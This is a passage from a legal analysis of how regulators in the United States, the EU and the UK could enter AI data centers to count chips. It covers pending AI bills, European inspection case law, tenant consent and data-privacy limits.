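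These clauses bind the company that signed the contract, and they apply only in places that hold the government's data or secrets. Cloud companies often keep that work in separate facilities, so a right to inspect them does not necessarily cover the hall where a commercial customer trains its models. If the contractor rents space in someone else's building, it also needs a lease that lets it bring inspectors in. A contractor that refuses can lose the contract, which is a serious loss for some companies but hardly matters to a developer that sells little to the government.

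Under these laws, a safety inspector, an air inspector and a Pentagon auditor could all enter the same data center, but none of them would have the authority to count its chips.

### The Megaspeed count

The 2026 dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows what can happen without an agreed count of chips. Members of Congress allege that Nvidia chips reached China through the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg earlier in the year that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed.

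At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Huang on whether this was true, and afterwards claimed that he had "demonstrably lied to Congress". Huang said he had not known that chips were being diverted. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". No court has ruled on these accusations.

Even if someone counted every chip, it would matter who counted them, when, and how. A supplier has no official power to enter its customer's data center and sees only what the customer or their contract allows. It also has a strong commercial reason to hope that the total is right. Someone could also move chips out the day after a correct count. And a count cannot show whether a customer in China is using the chips over the internet, which is a separate legal question from where the chips are.

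An official inspection can go wrong in all these ways too, but it would at least leave a dated record of serial numbers made by people with no stake in the sale. Both sides could then argue about particular chips instead of about whether to believe Huang.

Congress is now pursuing the matter with its existing powers. Hashim and colleagues report that a House Intelligence Committee briefing is due the following week, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick will face the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, and that subpoenas for Nvidia's board look likely. These steps can produce emails and sworn testimony about a count, but they cannot get anyone into a data center to inspect the racks.

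### What the FRONTIER Act opens to auditors

Three proposals before Congress would regulate the most advanced AI directly. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who would evaluate the models.

The oldest bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Three Democrats and three Republicans sponsored it, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill. Her Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

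The July text requires two kinds of outside checks on AI developers. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to judge whether the company's safety measures are good enough. The organization must report at least every six months.

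The auditor gets timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for the audit. The verification organization gets nearly the same access "upon request", and must state in its report any material limits on what it could see. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the verification organization's access as available "at any time". That sounds more like an unannounced inspection than "upon request" does, but a court would follow the bill's wording.

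Neither provision mentions premises, buildings or data centers. "Systems" could perhaps include the computers themselves, but the word appears in a list that ends with "all other information", so it more naturally means that the developer must let the auditor examine how its systems work. Congress could have named physical sites explicitly, as it did in 1950 with "premises or property". The July text does refer to "on-premises review", but as a protection for the developer, which may require auditors to read sensitive material at its offices and take no copies. Amazon treated the Federal Reserve's examiners in much the same way in 2019.

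Another problem is that the bill places the duty on the developer, and a developer that rents its computers cannot grant access to a building it does not control. Under this bill, OpenAI could open its own files to an auditor, but it could not on its own authority let the auditor into the data halls it uses at Abilene.

The registration rules would also produce a list of companies that doesn't show inspectors where the data centers are. A large developer would have to give the government the address of its headquarters and "each office it maintains in the United States", along with its main owners and contacts. A data center is not obviously an office, and developers would not have to list their chips.

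If a developer refuses access, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court to order compliance. These access provisions do not provide for a warrant. That makes sense when the company hires its own checker and no official visits the site, but it means an official who needs to see the hardware cannot use these provisions to seek a warrant.

Inspection matters most for emergency orders. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The summary mentions no inspection to check that a developer has stopped training when ordered to. The government would have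 to rely on the company's word, its verification organization or a whistleblower, unless it already had evidence for a criminal search warrant.

### Evaluators in the company and licenses for models

The SAFE AI Act goes further. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced an outline of the bill on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promising civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". A discussion draft followed by early December. The proposal has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

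The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Unlike a resident inspector at a nuclear plant, an evaluator at a developer's San Francisco headquarters may be a thousand miles from the chips. Evaluators need a network connection and the developer's cooperation to test a model, but they don't need to enter the data center.

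Another part of the draft would give officials a much better reason to visit data centers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. Computing power is the most measurable of those inputs. If CAISI capped the computing power a developer could use, someone would have to check how many chips the developer had and how it was using them. An evaluator who tested only the finished model could not check this.

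The third proposal is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, after checks by independent verification organizations. A licensing law like this could make on-site access a condition of the license. But because the license would cover the release of a model, it would give the government little leverage over an operator that only rents out buildings, or over a developer that keeps its best model to itself.

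Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Their comparison describes testing, licensing and emergency orders, but does not mention a right to enter data centers or a warrant procedure in any of the bills. A short comparison could easily omit such a clause, so it is weaker evidence about SAFE and MONITOR than the July text is about FRONTIER. Still, all three bills appear to focus on examining the model and the company.

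Leaving out entry is defensible for bills about dangerous models, since a tester can learn more about a cyberattack risk from the model than from the building. It works less well for a limit on computing or an order to stop. Adding entry later would also take time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency orders would be available almost at once.

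### The White House deadline for auditors

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. They do not identify a law that requires developers to comply.

A White House deadline does not by itself create a legal duty. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July bill, would create a general duty to hire auditors, so its sponsors evidently thought that such a duty needed legislation.

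Developers may well comply anyway. The June order against Anthropic showed that the administration could take a model off the market at short notice, and LawAI describes the result as a de facto licensing regime. A company hoping to release a model in the spring has good reason to hire an auditor by December 31, whether or not a court would force it to. That auditor would see only what its contract with the developer allowed and would have no right to enter an operator's building.

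If a developer resisted, the government's most promising statute would probably be section 705 of the Defense Production Act, assuming it is still in force. The section lets the president demand information and inspect premises, but it does not mention making a company hire and pay a private inspector. *Loper Bright*, a case about herring boats, raised nearly the same question. The law clearly allowed observers on board, but the parties disputed who had to pay them. The Supreme Court sent that question back to the lower courts to decide without deferring to the agency.

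## Entry powers in the European Union and the United Kingdom

American inspectors need statutory authority to enter a business and, unless an exception applies, a warrant. European inspectors also need legal authority, but no general rule requires them to get a judge's approval first. European courts consider whether the law limits the inspectors' powers closely enough and whether a judge can properly review the inspection before or after it happens.

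The main text is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom and every EU member state. It gives everyone a right to respect for "his private and family life, his home and his correspondence". A state may interfere with that right only under a law, for one of several listed aims, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". Article 8 does not mention warrants. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it to national inspectors. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg reviews inspections by the EU's own inspectors under a nearly identical right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

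### How companies gained the protection of the home

Most of the case law comes from competition inspections, in which officials arrive unannounced at companies they suspect of fixing prices. In January 1987, officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, came to the German chemical company Hoechst to look for evidence of a plastics cartel. Hoechst turned them away because no court had authorized a search. The Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ecus (the euro's forerunner) a day. A Frankfurt court refused a search warrant, then granted one, and the officials got in in early April, about ten weeks after their first attempt.

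In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice ruled for the Commission. It held that Article 8 protected personal freedom and did not cover business premises, but it recognized a broader principle of EU law that protects companies as well as people from arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. The Commission therefore had to state what it was investigating and why. Its officials could ask to see the contents of a cupboard, but if the company resisted, they needed help from the national authorities, who had to follow national procedure. A national judge could check that the planned force was not arbitrary or excessive, but could not decide whether the investigation was necessary.

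The European Court of Human Rights soon took a wider view of Article 8. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), about a search of a lawyer's office, it held that a "home" could include professional premises, though it suggested that states might have more freedom to enter them than private homes.

The European Court of Human Rights extended the protection of Article 8 to companies in *Colas Est v. France* (2002). On November 19, 1985, French officials had raided 56 road-building companies at once and taken several thousand documents. An ordinance of 1945 let them do this without a warrant. The court accepted that a state might have wider powers over a company's offices than over a person's home, but it found that France had breached Article 8 because the officials alone decided the number, length and scope of inspections. No judge had authorized the raids, and no senior police officer was present.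 By the time of the judgment, France had changed its law to require a judge's authorization.

*Colas Est* left open whether a judge's later review could make up for a missing warrant. The Strasbourg court answered that question in *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014). Czech competition officials had visited a bakery company in 2003 to investigate bread prices, and fined it 300,000 koruna (about €11,000 in 2014) for stopping them from examining some of its correspondence. The Czech courts upheld the fine without examining the facts that had led the officials to inspect. The Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 8 by four votes to three. It held that a later review could replace a warrant only if it covered whether the inspection was lawful and necessary, which the Czech review had not. The court also objected that no rule required the officials to destroy the copies they had taken.

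The same principle applies to routine checks. In *Italgomme Pneumatici v. Italy* (2025), the court ruled against Italy over tax inspections of business premises because Italian law gave the tax authorities almost unlimited discretion over when to enter and what to examine, without adequate judicial review. The ruling matters more for data centers than the cartel cases do, because tax officials may visit businesses they do not suspect of wrongdoing.

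### The Commission's competition powers today

Regulation 1/2003 governs the Commission's competition inspections. Under Article 20, officials may enter a company's premises, land and vehicles, examine and copy records in any form, question staff and seal rooms. When the Commission orders an inspection by formal decision, the company must submit to it. The decision must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, the starting date, the penalties for refusal and the right to challenge the decision in the EU courts. The Commission consults the national competition authority beforehand but does not have to warn the company.

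Commission officials cannot force their way in. If the company resists, the member state must help them, with police if needed. Where national law requires a court's permission for that help, the Commission must apply for it, and can do so in advance in case the company refuses. The court has only the limited role set out in *Hoechst*. It may ask the Commission to explain its suspicions, but may not demand the Commission's file.

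Article 21 covers other premises, including the homes of directors and staff. The Commission must reasonably suspect that someone is keeping business records there that may help prove a serious violation. It must also get permission from a national court before it enters, which EU competition law does not require for a company's head office.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its yearly turnover for refusing an inspection, plus daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover until it complies. It can also fine companies for interfering with evidence. In 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million because someone had broken a seal on a room where officials had left documents overnight.

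*Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015) tested whether this scheme satisfies Article 8. In March 2011 the Commission inspected Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, over the prices it charged for electricity to run trains. Its officials had heard before the inspection about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals. They found papers about the terminals, and the Commission ordered a second inspection before the first had ended. A third followed in July.

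The Court of Justice held that the Commission had not needed a warrant, because EU judges could review the inspection decision afterwards on both the law and the facts, a review the Czech bakery had been denied. But the court annulled the second and third inspection decisions. The officials did not need to know about the terminals to investigate electricity prices, and knowing about them had made it easier to collect evidence outside the subject of the first inspection. A similar rule would be useful for data center inspections, because an official sent to check the locks could otherwise arrive with a list of chips that another agency wanted to find.

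Review after an inspection can have consequences. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled 2017 inspections of French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the interviews that gave rise to its suspicions. A court can stop the Commission from using documents it should not have taken, but officials will still have seen them. A six-year wait is a particular concern for a company if inspectors have copied information that would be useful to a competitor.

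Competition inspections are also an imperfect model for a routine chip count. The Commission must have sufficiently serious indications of a violation before it orders an inspection, so it could not choose companies at random.

### Random checks under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 provides for random checks. It sets cybersecurity rules for important sectors and covers "data centre service providers". The directive defines a data center service to include the building, the power supply and the cooling. The rules generally apply to a company if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million.

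Larger providers, roughly those with 250 staff or turnover above €50 million, count as "essential". Under Article 32, national authorities must be able to subject them to on-site inspections, random checks and security audits. Smaller providers are usually only "important". Article 33 also allows on-site inspections of these companies but does not mention random checks. Authorities act after receiving evidence or another sign that a company may be breaking the rules.

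The directive's preamble says that the term does not cover a company's internal data center, which it owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains models only in its own building might therefore escape the data center rules, although it could come under NIS2 in another way, for instance by selling cloud services. (The EU's financial rules, in the Digital Operational Resilience Act, reach data centers through their bank customers.)

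NIS2 inspectors check security, but their work partly overlaps with a chip count. Regulation 2024/2690, which sets out the detailed security requirements, requires data center providers to keep a complete and accurate inventory of their assets. An inspector could reasonably pick some machines on the floor and check whether the inventory lists them. In a colocation building, though, most of the valuable machines belong to tenants, and the operator's inventory need not include them.

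Each member state has to pass its own law before a directive can give inspectors a right to enter a building. That law determines whether inspectors need a warrant, how much notice they give and what happens if the company refuses. For essential companies, NIS2 requires member states to set the maximum fine for breaking its security and reporting duties at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It largely leaves the penalty for keeping an inspector out to the member states.

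Most EU member states missed the October 17, 2024 deadline for writing the NIS2 Directive into national law. The Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 the following month and sent a second warning to 19 of them in May 2025. Germany's law took effect in December 2025 and Austria's in October 2026. France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain had still not finished theirs at the end of 2025.

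Ireland's delay affected other countries because a data center or cloud company answers mainly to the state where it makes its cybersecurity decisions, and many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. If such a company runs a data center in Frankfurt, German officials may need a request from their Irish counterparts before they can act.

Germany allows routine entry without a warrant. Its NIS2 law requires essential companies to admit officials of the federal cybersecurity office during normal business hours. The German constitution protects the home and requires a judge's order to search it, and in a 1971 case about a dry-cleaning business, the Federal Constitutional Court held that this protection extends to business premises. But the court did not treat ordinary regulatory visits as searches, and it allowed them without a judge's order if a statute authorized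 them and made their purpose and scope clear, the visit was necessary for that purpose, and officials came when the business was normally open. These conditions resemble the *Burger* test, but they apply to businesses in general, so a German court does not first have to decide that running a data center is a closely regulated industry.

### Models and systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission direct authority over developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers, which began on August 2, 2026, do not include the power to enter their premises.

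Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information, including the technical file that developers must keep, which records how much computing, time and energy it took to train the model. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate serious risks. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

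A court would be unlikely to read Article 92 as granting a power as intrusive as entry to a developer's data center. The article's "technical means" could arguably include a machine there, but the phrase is about interfaces and code, and the article concerns access to the model. When EU legislators want officials to enter a building, they write the word "premises", as they did in the competition regulation.

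When the same company develops both a model and an AI system built on it, such as a chatbot, Article 75 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives the Commission's AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the system. Market surveillance authorities enforce product rules, and a 2019 regulation lets them inspect sites without notice. They may enter any premises that a company "uses" for its business, which could include a rented data hall.

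The Commission therefore has a power to enter premises, but only to inspect finished products. An inspector could look for evidence that a chatbot breaks the rules for AI systems, but using the same power to check how many chips had trained the underlying model would be a stretch. Neither regulation clearly sets out how the Commission would enter if the occupant refused, as Article 20 does for competition cases, and neither lets EU officials enter a building in the United States.

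The Commission's lack of power to enter premises matters most for the act's computing threshold. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can ask a developer for the figure but cannot enter the data center to check it.

### The United Kingdom's bill

English law has required officials to have legal authority to enter private property at least since *Entick v Carrington* (1765), in which a writer successfully sued the king's messengers for breaking into his house and taking his papers. An act of Parliament can give that authority without requiring a warrant. British courts can declare such an act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights but cannot strike it down.

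The UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). It then proposed to regulate their security through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025. The government justified the proposal by pointing out that 28 percent of British businesses, and 62 percent of large ones, rely on data center services.

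As introduced, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) covers any data center whose computers can draw at least 1 megawatt. The threshold rises to 10 megawatts if the building only provides computing for the business that owns or manages it. One megawatt is not much for AI, since it would power fewer than ten standard Nvidia racks, or about 700 GPUs. Ten megawatts would power about 7,000 GPUs.

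These thresholds suit a chip count better than the EU's do, because they measure the building's computing capacity instead of the company's staff and turnover. They also cover a developer's private training hall if it is large enough. The bill exempts data centers run by the intelligence agencies, and commercial services to the extent that they handle government material classified as secret or top secret. In August 2026 Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment that would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, extend the bill to a smaller site if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

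Inspectors would use a power that regulations made in 2018 already provide for other essential services. *Power of inspection* reproduces regulation 16, which lets an inspector enter business premises "at any reasonable time" with reasonable grounds to believe that entry may be "necessary or helpful". The text does not mention a warrant or force. Once inside, the inspector can examine or remove equipment, copy documents, take statements and run tests. The operator may have to pay the reasonable costs.

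An inspector can also order the operator not to move or alter anything relevant. In a chip count, such an order could stop a company from shipping out racks while officials checked the rest. In the United States, *Patel* allowed officers to guard records before a hearing only if they reasonably suspected that someone would tamper with them.

The power to remove equipment goes further than most American inspection statutes allow, but the regulation gives operators some protection. Before removing or freezing anything, the inspector must take proportionate steps so that the operator can still meet its own security duties. Anything removed must stay secure, and the operator must get a notice identifying it as far as practicable. Inspectors may use these powers only to check compliance with the cybersecurity regulations, so, as in the EU, they could test an inventory but not enforce a limit on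 AI training.

The bill would add a duty to tell the operator, before the inspection, what may happen if it does not cooperate. Because the UK Parliament text sets no minimum period, an inspector could apparently give this notice on arrival. The bill would also protect confidential communications with lawyers and rule out visits to premises abroad, though inspectors could still demand documents stored there.

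If an operator refuses, the regulator can serve an enforcement notice, impose a fine and eventually seek an injunction. The operator can appeal against the notice to a tribunal, so a company that refuses gets a better hearing than one that lets the inspectors in, which would have to challenge the visit through judicial review. Liz Kendall, the minister in charge, states on the bill's front page that its provisions are compatible with the Convention. She may well be right, but after *Delta Pekárny* their compatibility could depend on how closely a British judge was prepared to examine the reasons for a particular visit.

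### National security directions and the bill's progress

A separate part of the bill comes closer to the power an AI regulator would want. If an actual or threatened security compromise of a regulated company's systems created a risk to national security, a minister could order the company to do something, such as disable equipment, or to stop doing something. The minister could keep the order secret. Inspectors could then enter to check that the company had obeyed, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that entry "may be expedient".

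If intruders took control of an AI model running in a British data center, the minister could order the company to switch off the machines and send someone to confirm that they were off, a check that the emergency orders in the American FRONTIER Act seem to lack. The minister could not use this power just because a training run was very large. Under the bill as introduced, obstructing the inspection could cost up to £10 million, with penalties for continued refusal limited to £50,000 a day. Disobeying the shutdown order could eventually cost up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. A company with something to hide might accept the smaller penalty and keep the inspector out, although a court could still order it to comply.

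Some members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber, wanted powers specifically for AI. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones that refers to a proposed clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The amendment has no effect unless both houses agree to it. The government's own addition was narrower. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on October 19 to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

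The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It passed the House of Commons on June 16 and had its committee stage in the Lords in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, its data center provisions will not apply until the government sets a date for them, unless Parliament has changed that part of the original text.

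### Paying for a refusal

| | Judge's approval beforehand | Notice to the company | Force | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety | A warrant if the owner refuses | Normally none | Officials go to court | No penalty until the company defies a warrant or court order |
| EU competition | For homes, and elsewhere if national law requires it to overcome resistance | None required | National police can help | Up to 1% of yearly turnover, plus daily penalties |
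| NIS2 | Depends on national law | Depends on national law; random checks allowed | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No power of entry | A written request with a deadline | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| UK bill, ordinary inspections | None mentioned | A notice of consequences, with no minimum period | None mentioned | An enforcement notice, a fine or an injunction |

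Apart from the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which give no power of entry, these systems can all allow an inspector to arrive without warning, and none relies mainly on forced entry. They differ most in who bears the risk when a company thinks an inspection is unlawful. An American employer can demand a warrant without penalty, but a company that refuses a Commission competition inspection can be fined 1 percent of its turnover even though no judge has reviewed the case. The company can ask the EU courts to suspend or annul the inspection decision, but the inspectors will normally have finished long before the courts rule.

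In the United States, that arrangement would violate *Patel*'s precompliance review rule unless the industry was closely regulated. Congress could copy the random checks in NIS2 or the British megawatt thresholds without much constitutional difficulty, but it could safely copy the European fines for refusal only if it also let officials get an ex parte warrant first.

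## Tenants' data, trade secrets and compensation

An ex parte warrant can let an American inspector enter a data center without warning, but much of what is inside may belong to companies that the warrant does not name. Suppose an agency wants to count the AI chips in a hall that an operator rents to three tenants. A cloud provider has 12,000 registered chips there, an AI developer has 7,500 and a bank has 500. Each tenant keeps its machines in a locked cage. The operator owns the building, the power equipment and the cooling, but none of the chips.

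### Whose consent counts

In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police had unlawfully searched a rented house near Macon, Georgia, even though the landlord had given them permission. He had visited the house in 1958, got no answer at the door and smelled whiskey mash. He called the police and let them enter through a window, and an officer found a still and 1,300 gallons of mash. The government argued that a landlord may enter to check for damage and could send the police in his place. The Court replied that the officers had entered to look for a still, and that the government's argument would leave tenants' homes secure only at their landlords' discretion.

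In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk in Pomona, California, unlocked a guest's room for police who were looking for an armed robber. The Supreme Court set aside the guest's conviction because the right to refuse the search belonged to the guest, who had not authorized the clerk to give it up. Hotel guests accept that maids and repairmen will enter their rooms, but only to do their jobs.

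The general rule comes from *United States v. Matlock* (1974), in which a woman let police search a bedroom she said she shared with a robbery suspect. One person can consent to a search that affects another if both use the property and have "joint access or control for most purposes", but owning the property is not enough.

In the shared hall, the operator can therefore admit inspectors to the loading dock, corridors and electrical rooms, and show them its own records, such as the power readings for each cage. A private cage, however, has a metal perimeter fence and a lock, as 11:11 Systems (2024) describes it in its colocation terms. HPE, which sells a cloud service housed in Equinix data centers, lists emergencies and technical work for the customer among the reasons its staff may enter the space. Permission to enter for such reasons does not let the operator bring in an inspector. An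 inspector could count the racks visible through the fence from the aisle but could not open the gate.

*Chapman* and *Stoner* involved searches of living quarters for evidence of crime, so a court might give a server cage somewhat less protection. But the Supreme Court has protected locked commercial premises since the Seattle warehouse case of 1967, and a tenant with its own lock and machines has a strong claim to that protection.

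Operators' contracts might seem to weaken that position, because many give the customer a license to use space instead of a lease. Centersquare's *Master Services Agreement* (2024) grants a license to use space and power, and Switch calls its license "limited, revocable". Under a clause from an Equinix lease, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Colocation Clause in Contracts*, agreements with customers create no real property interest. The government could argue that a tenant with no property interest in the space cannot object when the operator lets inspectors enter it.

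That argument is weak. Under *Matlock*, authority to consent does not depend on the refinements of property law, and a hotel guest usually has only a license too. An older Equinix contract gives the customer "exclusive use" of its cages, which is hard to reconcile with joint control. The tenant also owns the servers, whatever its rights in the floor space.

A contract matters more if the tenant agrees in advance to admit inspectors. The audit clause in a contract between Equinix and Transport for London covers any regulator "having jurisdiction over Customer", provided the regulator signs a non-disclosure agreement. A clause like that would help the bank's own examiners, but not a chip-counting agency with no authority over banks. It also seems meant to let a customer bring in its regulator, not to let the operator invite one on the customer's behalf. Congress could make operators put a broader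 clause in every contract, but a tenant that signs only because the law leaves no alternative has hardly consented, which again raises the problem of unconstitutional conditions.

A warrant that names each tenant's cage is safer. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), police had a warrant to search a third-floor apartment, but the floor turned out to contain two. The Supreme Court excused the honest mistake, but wrote that officers who knew about the second apartment would have had to exclude it from their request. An agency with a compute registry would know that the hall had three tenants, so it would need to show the judge why its inspection plan covered each of them.

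Counting chips also takes longer when a hall has several tenants. A random sample of about 300 chips is enough to check the whole hall for a shortfall of one in a hundred, but each tenant answers only for its own chips. To get the same assurance about each tenant, inspectors would have to check nearly 300 chips in the cloud provider's cage, nearly 300 in the developer's and about 225 of the bank's 500. The total is more than 800, and the bank, which has the fewest chips, would have almost half of them examined.

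### Counting machines and reading what is on them

An inspector who counts a cloud provider's chips would still need records about the provider's customers to learn who is using them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects those records, and it typically covers cloud companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The act, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars a company that offers computing services to the public from knowingly giving customer records "to any governmental entity". A separate provision restricts disclosure of the contents of customers' communications to anyone.

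There are exceptions for consent and some emergencies. The government can also compel disclosure through the right legal process, which depends on what information it wants.

| What the inspector wants from the cloud provider | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| The number, model and serial numbers of the provider's own chips | Nothing, because these are not records about a customer |
| A customer's name, address, means of payment, session times and types of service | A subpoena, which an agency can issue itself if a statute allows |
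| Other usage records, such as which chips ran a customer's job | The customer's consent, a criminal search warrant, or a court order tied to a criminal investigation |
| Customers' files, probably including training data and model weights | Consent or, in practice, a criminal search warrant |

The table omits administrative warrants because the act requires a warrant issued under the rules of criminal procedure. An inspector who has lawfully entered the cloud provider's cage with a judge's order to count the chips still cannot demand the logs that show how each customer used them. Congress would have to amend the act or write an exception into the inspection law to allow such a demand.

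The act treats the other companies in the hall differently. An operator that rents out only space and power does not provide data storage or processing, so the act probably does not cover its meter readings. The bank is not a cloud company, but the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricts federal access to its individual customers' records. That law's exception for the bank's supervisors would not cover an inspector sent to count chips. The AI developer has no customers' data to protect on machines that only train its own models. If the same machines also run a public chatbot, they may hold millions of private conversations. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal court decision on whether the Fourth Amendment protects those conversations once the AI company has them.

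Even where the Stored Communications Act allows disclosure, the company may have a constitutional objection. In 2018 New York City ordered home-rental platforms to report every short-term rental in the city each month. The reports had to include the host's name, address, phone number and email, the number of nights, the fees and the account that received the money. The penalty for each missing listing was the greater of $1,500 or the platform's fees from that listing over the past year. The city's lawyers at first read this in a way that would have exposed Airbnb to more than $1 billion in penalties for a single year.

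In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal trial court in Manhattan preliminarily blocked the law before it took effect. The city argued that the platforms had no privacy interest in the information because it was mostly about the hosts. Relying on *Patel*, the Los Angeles hotel case, Engelmayer found that platforms have their own reasons to keep such records private, since rivals could exploit them and customers might leave. He also found that the platforms had not given up their rights by complying with earlier, narrower subpoenas.

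Engelmayer counted in the city's favor that nobody would enter the platforms' offices and that the law specified exactly what they had to hand over. But he called the scale of the demand "breathtaking", because it amounted to a copy of each platform's New York user database every month, indefinitely, with no suspicion about any particular host. The city had issued only 15 targeted subpoenas to the two platforms that sued, so it could hardly show that subpoenas did not work. The law also lacked precompliance review. Engelmayer worried that if he upheld it, a city could demand every patient record from its doctors to look for billing fraud.

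The platforms did not show that they were likely to win under the Stored Communications Act. Their hosts had accepted privacy policies allowing disclosure to the authorities where the law required it, and Engelmayer thought this might count as consent. A cloud provider might satisfy the act by putting similar terms in its contracts, but it could still raise its own Fourth Amendment objection.

The ruling came from one trial judge, and Airbnb settled with the city in 2020. Its reasoning would still be a serious obstacle to a law that made cloud providers upload a monthly table of which customer used which chips. A compute registry is easier to defend because it describes the company's own equipment, changes slowly and does not need to name customers. But the number of chips a company owns is also commercially sensitive, so a registry law should let the company take objections to a neutral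 decision-maker.

Customers have traditionally had little protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. Hans (2018) points out in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* that this leaves only the business to object when a regulator collects data about its customers, and the business may not want to fight its regulator.

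The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google hand over data on phones near the scene. The Court held six to three that this was a search, even though the phones' owners had agreed to let Google record their locations. Justice Elena Kagan compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) concludes that this lays the groundwork for protecting many kinds of personal data in the cloud, although the doctrine survives. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the location data as Chatrie's "papers and effects", according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

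An AI developer that keeps its model weights on rented servers could use both arguments, because the weights are its own files and it has good reason to keep them private. But *Chatrie* was about a person's movements, and the Court may see less need to protect a corporation's data. The developer would find it harder to protect the cloud provider's billing records. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could extend to a shopper's purchase history, but the Court has not gone that far.

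Information can also leak after the government has collected it. In 2014 New York's taxi commission released records of individual trips in response to a public-records request. It had disguised the cab and driver numbers with a hash, a calculation that turns each number into a string of characters. A computer scientist recovered the original numbers, and a student then matched photographs of celebrities getting into cabs with the trips they had taken. Chip serial numbers follow a pattern, as taxi numbers do, so if an agency published a simple hash of each one, someone could recover them in the same way.

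### What a count gives away

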